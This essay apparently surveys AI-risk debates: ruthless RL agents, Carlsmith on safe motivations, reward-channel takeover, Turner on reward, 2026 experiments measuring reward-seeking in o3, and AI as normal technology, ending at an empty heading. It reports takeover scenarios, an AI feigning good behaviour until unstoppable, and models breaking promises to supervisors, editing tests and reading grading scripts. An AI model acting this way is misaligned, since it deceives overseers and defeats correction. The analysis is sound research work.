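The two forecasts also differ in how many systems they cover. Gooen's is about what will replace language models, presumably as the industry's main product, while Byrnes's requires only one developer to build something ruthless and powerful enough. If twenty companies each have a 95 per cent chance of choosing a safe design, and they choose independently, the chance that all twenty do so is 36 per cent. Byrnes made a similar point in the thread when he said that people like doing science and making impressive demonstrations even without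 a profit motive, citing AlphaZero's successor MuZero. He added that this matters more to people who, like him, think superintelligence will take new ideas and not much hardware. If it takes an enormous budget, the few companies that can afford it will have to care what customers think.

Finally, the classification of future AI depends on what developers choose to build. The council's beliefs don't affect whether a footbridge is a truss, but if Byrnes persuades developers that RL agents are ruthless, they may decide not to build any, and his forecast will fail because people believed it. He does better to say what will happen if developers carry on as they are. One commenter suggested setting the forecast aside and asking which routes to ruthless AI are most likely and how to close them. Gooen could join that discussion without first agreeing with Byrnes about how likely ruthless AI is.

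### Evidence that both sides can use

The good behaviour of current AI agents is only weak evidence for Gooen over Byrnes. Byrnes expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI, and his theory already predicts that language models will mostly behave well. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, interviewed him in February 2026 after trying the coding agent Claude Code. Shapira had expected it to be hard to build an agent that does a job and then stops, but Claude Code was capable, friendly and ready to wait for the next command. Shapira became slightly less worried as a result, but Byrnes did not.

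The growing share of RL in language model training is more informative. Byrnes cites several 2025 papers that play down what RL adds to imitation. A commenter on his February post objected that RL's share keeps increasing, so such papers will soon be out of date. If the commenter is right, Byrnes can say that developers are turning language models into the dangerous kind, while Gooen can say that customers still find the models obedient enough to buy even as they get more RL. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to find out whether models become more ruthless as RL contributes more to their abilities. Experiments on reward-seeking are relevant to this question.

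Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why he expects future AI to be the dangerous kind. Millions of language models run in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, they need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. If they keep whatever seems right, Byrnes says, their errors will pile up. He thinks they would have to select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this would outweigh what they had learned from human text.

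The commenter replied that people have made this kind of progress without becoming ruthless because they have social instincts. A model that imitated people well enough might learn to make discoveries as they do and keep their restraint. This is probably the best argument for Gooen's side, although the commenter thought developers were likely to create ruthless systems by accident.

### Do safe systems sell better?

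Gwern expected commercial pressure to turn tools into agents, while Gooen expects it to keep agents safe. Both could be right, because customers want to delegate work without getting unpleasant surprises.

There is certainly demand for reliability. Gooen pointed out that even a 1 per cent chance of severe failure is terrible for a company, and that many companies are trying to make reliable AI products and mostly failing. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. It proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on safety-critical "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. This supports Gooen's view of what customers in these areas need. But the institute wants the federal government to coordinate the investment, so it apparently doesn't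 trust the market to meet that need.

Byrnes replied that a very dangerous system would be clever enough to behave well until no one could stop it, like someone planning a coup. He added that even an openly indifferent system could earn money, as in his reward-button scheme.

A made-up example shows how much this weakens Gooen's claim. Of 100 possible designs, 60 are safe, 30 are dangerous and clumsy enough to show it, and 10 are dangerous but hide it. Customers reject the 30 clumsy designs, which cuts the dangerous share from 40 per cent to 14 per cent (10 of 70), so safety and sales are correlated. Now suppose the dangerous designs become cleverer, so that 30 hide the danger and only 10 show it. Customers reject those 10, and a third of the remaining 90 are dangerous. Market pressure therefore protects people least from the most capable systems, the ones that worry Byrnes.

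Gooen thought that making products work with high reliability would solve a lot of the alignment problem. One reply in the thread argued that reliability is part of the problem, since a coup is less dangerous if the plotters all have dementia. That comparison is unfair to Gooen if "reliable" includes doing what the owner wants when nobody is checking, but customers mostly see whether the work gets done, not how the product behaves unobserved.

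Customers also care more about harm to themselves than about harm to others. Another reader cited social media companies, which succeeded with opaque recommendation algorithms despite the damage to society. Somebody who had worked on music recommendations at a large technology company replied that the engineers understood these systems quite well, and that only the social side effects were hard to predict. The algorithms are therefore a poor example of a black box, but they still show that a product can sell well while harming others.

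Byrnes also speaks of a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that could invent new sciences and industries, as humanity has done. To win a share of that market, a company might accept risks that it would never take with a customer-service bot.

Gooen's correlation probably holds for faults that buyers can see and have to pay for. To extend it to superintelligence, he would need some reason to think people can tell, before deploying a system, whether it is secretly willing to turn on them. That is a better question for him and Byrnes than whether LLMs will last, because researchers can already work on it. A reliable test would also remove one of Byrnes's three objections, though he could still say somebody would build a ruthless system without using the test.

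### Carlsmith on whether useful AI needs unlimited goals

A few weeks before Byrnes's post, Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) discussed a similar argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith grants that if an AI has even slightly wrong long-term goals and pursues them extremely hard, it will create a world that is almost worthless to people, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He argues that developers can instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely and don't resist shutdown.

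If K means systems that pursue long-term goals without limit, Carlsmith accepts the general claim and disputes the classification. He takes seriously the worry that developers will create K systems on purpose because useful AI has to work towards distant results. But he replies that customers want results over years, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about all future galaxies. Many jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, may not need long-term goals. An AI told to make money over ten years might do so just because it was instructed to, without caring about the money for its own sake.

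Carlsmith concedes, however, that some useful systems will have to pursue long-term results, and that these systems will have at least some reason to seek power. If K includes them, the classification is true, and he has to attack the general claim instead. He argues that a system can have some reason to take over the world but not enough.

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 5 to the power it would gain by going rogue, −3 to going rogue at all, and a further −20 to failing. With a 90 per cent chance of success, its expected gain is 4.5 and its expected loss is 3 + 2 = 5, so it doesn't try. With a 99.9 per cent chance, the gain is almost 5 and the loss is 3.02, so it does. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume something like the second case, in which takeover is so easy that even a slight wish for power is enough. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options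 people can still restrict.

He wants the aversion to make AI reject certain actions because of what they are, as an honest person might refuse to lie now even if refusing led to five lies later. He thinks such motives can be somewhat wrong and still be safe, just as a program can recognise photographs of cats without a perfect idea of what a cat is. Producing the most catlike image possible would take a much more exact idea. He admits that an AI working hard towards a goal may find a harmful plan that its aversions don't cover. He also notes that an AI that won't break the law will find it harder to make money, other things being equal, which counts against Gooen's view that safe systems sell best.

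Byrnes could agree with Carlsmith that nobody needs to build a ruthless AI and still expect somebody to build one. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI to refuse power if its motives are strange. He hopes that safe, moderately capable systems will do a great deal of safety research first. That hope also rests on a forecast of which kind of AI will come first and by how many years, and he and Byrnes could compare their estimates.

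## Whether trained models seek reward

Gooen and Byrnes were arguing about AI that nobody has built yet. A related dispute is about whether reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. It concerns models that developers are already training, and by 2026 researchers were running experiments on it.

### The camera and the box

In "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

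If its reward goes up, the second hypothesis is right, and the agent's best plan is to keep the card there and stop anybody from removing it. The paper argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do something like this if it plans over the long term in a world it doesn't fully know. The argument has six assumptions, which are roughly these:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
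2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against hypotheses about the physical signal.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

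The first four assumptions explain why the agent would try the card, and the last two explain why people couldn't take it away. The agent can always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure, so it competes with people for energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an outcome in which people have no energy left for things like growing food.

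Cohen allows for exceptions. An agent that had only ever seen chess boards might never consider the computer that records its wins, which would violate the third assumption. An agent that cared only about the next few minutes might not think the test worth its time, which would violate the fourth.

### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, criticised arguments of this type in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot's network ran shortly beforehand, which were probably for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot can learn the job this way without its network ever computing anything about the button.

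Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and that it could press the button itself. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press buttons, so the robot would end up leaving the rubbish on the floor. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

One common reply is that training selects for high reward, so it will produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who mainly aim to do that. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

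Another reply cites proofs that some RL algorithms arrive at the policy that earns the most reward, but these proofs assume much more thorough exploration than a real agent can do. A person who learned that way would end up travelling across the world to take cocaine. Turner points out that an AI would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

His essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make rewarded actions more likely. He is less sure about agents that search a lot before they act. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The answer may well differ between algorithms, so it helps to ask which one someone has in mind.

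### The argument written twice

"Reward maximiser" can mean a system that training has shaped by strengthening whatever earned reward, or a system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. LeCun relied on this difference in 2019 when he said that trained systems carry out their tasks with no regard to their objective.

With the first meaning, the argument is:

- General claim: sufficiently capable maximisers₁ try to take over the channel that delivers their reward.
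- Classification: RL builds maximisers₁.
- Conclusion: sufficiently capable systems built by RL try to take over the channel.

The classification is true almost by definition, since RL produces maximisers₁. The general claim fails because the robot that cares about rubbish is a maximiser₁ that doesn't want reward, and nothing about how RL works rules out such a robot.

With the second meaning, it is:

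- General claim: sufficiently capable maximisers₂ try to take over the channel that delivers their reward.
- Classification: RL builds maximisers₂.
- Conclusion: sufficiently capable systems built by RL try to take over the channel.

The six assumptions now give the general claim much more support, but the classification no longer follows from what RL is and has to be shown separately. An argument that combines the easier premise from each version uses K in two different senses.

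Turner accepts the second general claim in at least one case, that of AIXI. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and then control its own reward forever, unless it had something like a constant reward function. But he doesn't think training produces anything like AIXI. So his crux is the classification, at least for this route to disaster.

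Cohen thinks capable agents will have to be maximisers₂. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To play well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then do that, which he considers the same as deliberately pursuing reward. The example shows that such an agent has to use reward as evidence, but it doesn't quite show that the agent wants reward for its own sake. A person can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from the score without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard.

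Even if Turner is right, the rubbish robot might still take over its reward channel. His collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that an AI would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. If the robot acted for that reason rather than because it wanted reward, the conclusion would be true even though this argument for it fails.

### Language models have read about reward

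Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he assumed that an agent has no knowledge of reward early in RL, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before RL starts. If thinking about what the grader will reward improves a model's score, RL can make the model do it more often. In a later essay, Turner says he finds reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

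He has also specified what would prove him wrong. An RL-trained system would have to choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied settings. It would have to do this without instructions or demonstrations, and also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns it. As evidence for his view, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

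The many reports of models cheating at coding tasks don't meet this standard, because a model can cheat without thinking about reward. Alexander Meinke, an AI safety researcher, gives examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (December 2026). The boat that went round in circles found an unintended way to score highly but had no concept of reward. Another model might notice that it could write the expected test results straight into its program, but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model behaves as its developers intended, but it is seeking reward. Counting how often models cheat is therefore a poor way to test whether they seek reward.

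### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which Meinke co-authored with a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The test separates the two by changing what the model believes.

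One experiment uses two copies of a model, each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy learns that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If each copy writes loops the way it believes the grader prefers, its beliefs about the grader are affecting its behaviour more than its beliefs about users.

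Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. The second party is included because, when Højmark and colleagues tried documents about one party at a time, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so nobody could tell whom the models were trying to please.

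To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it correctly identified this for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it means the method has been tested only imperfectly on models whose aims are known.

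The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one RL run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each version to cover three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

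Choosing between quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also ran the test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who insist on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

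| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The researchers prefer to compare odds when measuring coding style, because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 has little room to move. The same calculation works for the promise. For the late version, the odds of breaking it are 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, in the first case and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1, in the second, so beliefs about the grader changed the odds by a factor of about 68. For the early version, the factor was about 2.

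The 9 per cent figure is less comforting than it looks, because the late model was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. In the 9 per cent condition, it usually kept its promise even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar widening between the early and late versions.

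Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style question, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that cheats. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that the models had acquired a broader habit of satisfying the grader.

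### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Researchers have also begun to work out why such a habit would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that treats a tendency such as breaking promises as a trait that becomes more or less common during training, and measures which training pressures are responsible. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking itself more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

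*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates such calculations with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads if those who have it tend to leave more offspring. In training, reward takes the place of offspring. In a toy model, a trait that the reward function ignored still became more common if it tended to accompany good actions, and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread at all. This supports Turner's concession, because language models can display reward-seeking from the beginning.

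*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much weight a behaviour gains from each batch of training:

gain = c × π × A

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how far those attempts score above the average for the same task, and c is a constant for the training method. A related equation, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains in 318 runs fairly well (correlation 0.79).

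The formula can show why variety matters, using invented numbers. Suppose that a useful habit specific to one kind of task appears in 20 per cent of attempts at it, and that reasoning about the grader appears in 2 per cent of attempts at anything. Both have an A of 1. After 100 batches of one kind of task, the habit has gained 20c and the reasoning 2c. If developers instead divide the 100 batches among 20 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit gets five batches and gains only 1c. Reasoning about the grader helps with all of them, so it still gains 2c and is now ahead. (This keeps the shares fixed, whereas in practice they would change as a behaviour spread.)

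Turner had noticed this possibility in 2022. He wrote that if an agent is trained on both mazes and sonnets, perhaps every task strengthens its reward-related thoughts, while only some tasks strengthen its other habits.

But trying to do what the user meant also works on many kinds of task. Suppose the grader and the user agree about 980 tasks in 1,000. Reward-seeking then has an advantage over sincere helpfulness only on the other 20, where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Training on varied tasks may favour both strategies over narrow habits, but if the grader made no mistakes, reward alone wouldn't favour either strategy over the other.

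When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add training tasks on which that goal scores badly. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly will do well on the new tasks too. However, their o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because they come from one run rather than a comparison of varied and narrow training.

### From pleasing a grader to seizing the channel

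The o3 results are good evidence that RL can move a model towards being a maximiser₂. They are also evidence against the view that training only builds habits and leaves a model indifferent to its grader. Turner doesn't hold that view, since he expected capable agents to have some weaker values concerning reward. On the promise task, though, the late model's beliefs about its grader clearly outweighed its beliefs about its developers.

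The experiments use a weaker definition than Turner's. Højmark and colleagues count a model as seeking reward to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This includes models that please the grader to protect some other goal, perhaps from being changed by further training, and models that never try to influence the reward signal. The o3 results therefore wouldn't settle Turner's prediction, and people who cite them should say which kind of reward-seeker they mean.

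Nobody yet knows how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find it. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one person's course project. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up.

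The tested versions of o3 had not received safety training, so its effect is also unclear. Safety training might make a model care about honesty, or it might only teach the model that graders check for honesty. Researchers could run the same test before and after safety training to find out. They would also need harder cases to learn how strong the tendency is, because switching quotation marks doesn't require a model to give anything up, and most of the tasks were short. Some authority that the researchers didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence a model more than the grader does.

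Even complete answers to these questions would not prove the general claim. The experiments measured whether models do what they think a grader likes, not whether they would take control of the grader. Some versions of o3 did look for the grading script and read it, but reading the script is much less drastic than preventing anyone from ever changing it.

Whether a reward-seeker would try to take over its reward channel depends largely on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a task lasts 50 steps and a takeover would need 5,000. A model that cares only about its score on this task has no reason to begin, but one that cares about all its future scores might have a very good reason if it thought it could succeed. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish these models, because both would choose the quotation marks they think the grader likes.

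The fact that o3 didn't try to seize anything also isn't evidence against Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, because their claim is about much more capable agents. That claim depends on assumptions about long-term planning, testing with little loss of reward, and beating people in a contest, none of which the 2026 experiments examined. Turner probably wouldn't dispute most of these assumptions for an agent like AIXI. He and Cohen should therefore be most interested in whether RL makes models care about reward beyond the current task, a narrower question than the one they argued about in 2022.

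## Whether AI is a normal technology

The two-premise form can support reassurance as well as alarm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known argument of this kind in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Here K is the class of normal technologies, and the argument is roughly:

- General claim: normal technologies spread slowly, and people can manage their dangers by ordinary means, such as regulation, audits and better security.
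- Classification: AI is a normal technology.
- Conclusion: AI will spread slowly, and people can manage its dangers by ordinary means.

A reassuring argument needs a stronger general claim than a warning does. Suppose ordinary means are enough to manage 95 of every 100 normal technologies. If AI is a normal technology, a 5 per cent chance of failing to manage it might still justify unusual precautions, even though it wouldn't justify predicting disaster.

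### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant when they call it normal. They use "AI is normal technology" in three ways: as a description of current AI, as a prediction about the foreseeable future, and as advice about how to treat it. A person can accept the description but reject the prediction.

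They would object to the reconstruction above. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in their newsletter that September, they deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their thesis is the causal claim that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when somebody develops it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

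This is the relevant feature, and we can use it to restate the argument without the word "normal": technologies whose main obstacles are external spread slowly and leave people time to manage them, and AI's main obstacles are external. The restatement also keeps the general claim from being true by definition, as it would be if "normal" just meant "slow to spread and manageable". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological.

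### The evidence, and a second argument inside the first

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for the general claim is electricity. Factories gained little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners just swapped steam engines for electric ones. The gains came once owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor point to industries such as steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, where companies cut corners until regulators made them bear the cost. They also give a counterexample, social media, where regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the product caused.

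Their evidence for the classification is that AI has met the same kinds of obstacle:

- In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.
- A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
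- AlphaZero mastered its games in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could only expand their tests on real roads as fast as safety allowed.

These examples support the description better than the prediction, because they only cover cases where people had to fit AI into their work. They don't show what would happen with a system that could do this itself.

The argument also has two conclusions, one about the economy and one about safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that they support them in largely different ways. The economic conclusion, that AI will spread slowly, depends on obstacles to adoption. The safety conclusion depends mainly on whether people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic conclusion and rejected the safety one in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the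 AI Debate* (2026). In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since hackers don't have to reorganise a company before they can use AI. They argue that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years and have become a standard part of defence.

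A technology can therefore be normal in one respect and not in the other. Asking only "is AI normal?" will not show which half Thompson doubts.

### Research that speeds itself up

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The scenario describes a way AI could stop being a normal technology.

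Lifland summarised the scenario in an interview with Filan (2026), *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, with AI's help, AI software advances 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. AI automates coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* explains the acceleration. A "superhuman coder" makes algorithmic progress five times as fast. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would probably take people about four years to reach without AI's help. At five times the speed, it would take less than ten months, and the speed keeps rising as the AI improves.

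Not all of the authors expected events to move this fast. In *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and by publication Kokotajlo's own median had moved a year later.

Improving its successors in this way is called recursive self-improvement (RSI) when an AI does it. Alexander treats RSI as a crux, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that it is "not a crux for us". Suppose an invention takes two years in the laboratory and then 20 years to spread. Making the research a hundred times faster shortens the total only from 22 years to just over 20, so RSI changes little if AI follows this pattern.

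*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project), Alexander's reply to their essay, begins by disputing the 20 years. In the scenario, AI also overcomes the external obstacles. Governments and companies hand over decisions because they fear that rivals will do so first, and AI-run factories make robots that build more robots. Both sides therefore agree that the obstacles are currently external, but they disagree about whether a clever enough system could remove them.

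### What the two sides agreed

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Participants looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which the others revised until it represented their views. They published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed on eleven points, in substance:

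1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be.
3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still regularly fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Alignment is unsolved.
7. AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
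8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

They use "strong AGI" to mean systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

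The first point is a considerable concession from the *AI 2027* side. It accepts that, until strong AGI, people whose tasks are automated will probably move to other tasks, and that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck. A footnote adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. The fourth point is more unexpected, since none of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

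Under that point, they all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That expectation now looks wrong, because AI systems were already settling well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026.

The sides still disagree about at least four things. The first is when strong AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon and think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The sides also disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about useful work, and about whether RSI would cause an explosion of progress or be limited by a shortage of something else, such as real-world data. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved. The other side agrees about weaker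 systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

### A double crux that nobody can check yet

The article's first two points answer the conditional questions used in double crux, although nobody involved presented it as an exercise in that technique. Narayanan and Kapoor would no longer be reassured if somebody deployed strong AGI within ten years, because in that world their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The *AI 2027* side apparently would not expect a radical break with the past if strong AGI never arrived, since they call AI without it a normal technology. The two sides disagree about whether "somebody will develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade", so that statement is a double crux.

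The parties largely settled the general claim about slow spread, at least for this debate. They also settled how to classify today's AI and, on one condition, much stronger AI. They left open the date on which the classification would change.

However, the second point is a smaller concession than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on people moving to work that AI can't yet do, and the definition of strong AGI rules out such work. They also think most of the obstacles lie in deployment, so their agreement about "deployed" strong AGI applies to a world where those obstacles have already been overcome.

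The words "in the near future" are just as important. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by, for example, scaling up language models. They say it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They think their framework might remain helpful if it arrived gradually. So the two sides have not settled how to classify strong AGI that emerges in 2070 after decades of slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor might still treat it as a normal technology, while *AI 2027* presumably would not.

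A forecast is also a poor crux if the only way to check it is to wait. Suppose one side gives strong AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and the other gives it 2 per cent, both spread evenly over the decade. The first side then gives an 82 per cent chance that strong AGI will not arrive in the first three years, and the second gives 99.4 per cent. If those years pass without it, an observer who started out undecided between the two sides should lower their confidence in the first only from 50 to 45 per cent. Even ten years without strong AGI would lower it only to 29 per cent.

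In such cases, CFAR advises treating the statement as the new S and searching again. The authors began that search by promising to develop measurements that could distinguish the two futures in advance. A reader's comment on the article suggested a good place to look, which is the difference between obstacles inside AI systems, such as poor reasoning, and obstacles outside them.

### How much of the work can AI speed up?

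In an August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan used Amdahl's law to describe this question. The law comes from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 60 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes only about 2.5 times as fast, but if it does 99 per cent at that speed, the whole job goes about 50 times as fast. Two people can therefore agree about how good AI is at the tasks it can do and expect quite different futures because they disagree about f, the share of the work AI does.

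New evidence from each side fits this description. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, estimates how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. In its August 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now doubles coding speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would amount to full automation of coding. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months (4.2 doublings), and coding would be fully automated in spring 2028. He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up today. Starting from there, with the same doubling time, full automation would arrive in spring 2030.

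Narayanan could accept these figures for coding. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If f is one third, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job 1.2 times as fast, and a twentyfold speed-up makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. But AI research is a different job, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over the rest of that job too, including choosing which experiments to run.

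Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those other parts in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and a budget of thousands of dollars. The researchers who had written the papers judged both attempts and rejected them. The agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data, and had left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. This is evidence for a smaller f, but it comes from only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their known views might have influenced the study, and that they recruited some collaborators who don't share them.

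Brendan, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cites contrary preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas are promising. Those tasks had answers that could be checked, whereas Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose open-ended questions, so both results could be right. The two sides could next examine whether progress on checkable tasks is enough to accelerate AI research as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it, but say they will follow the evidence closely.

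### Who has moved since

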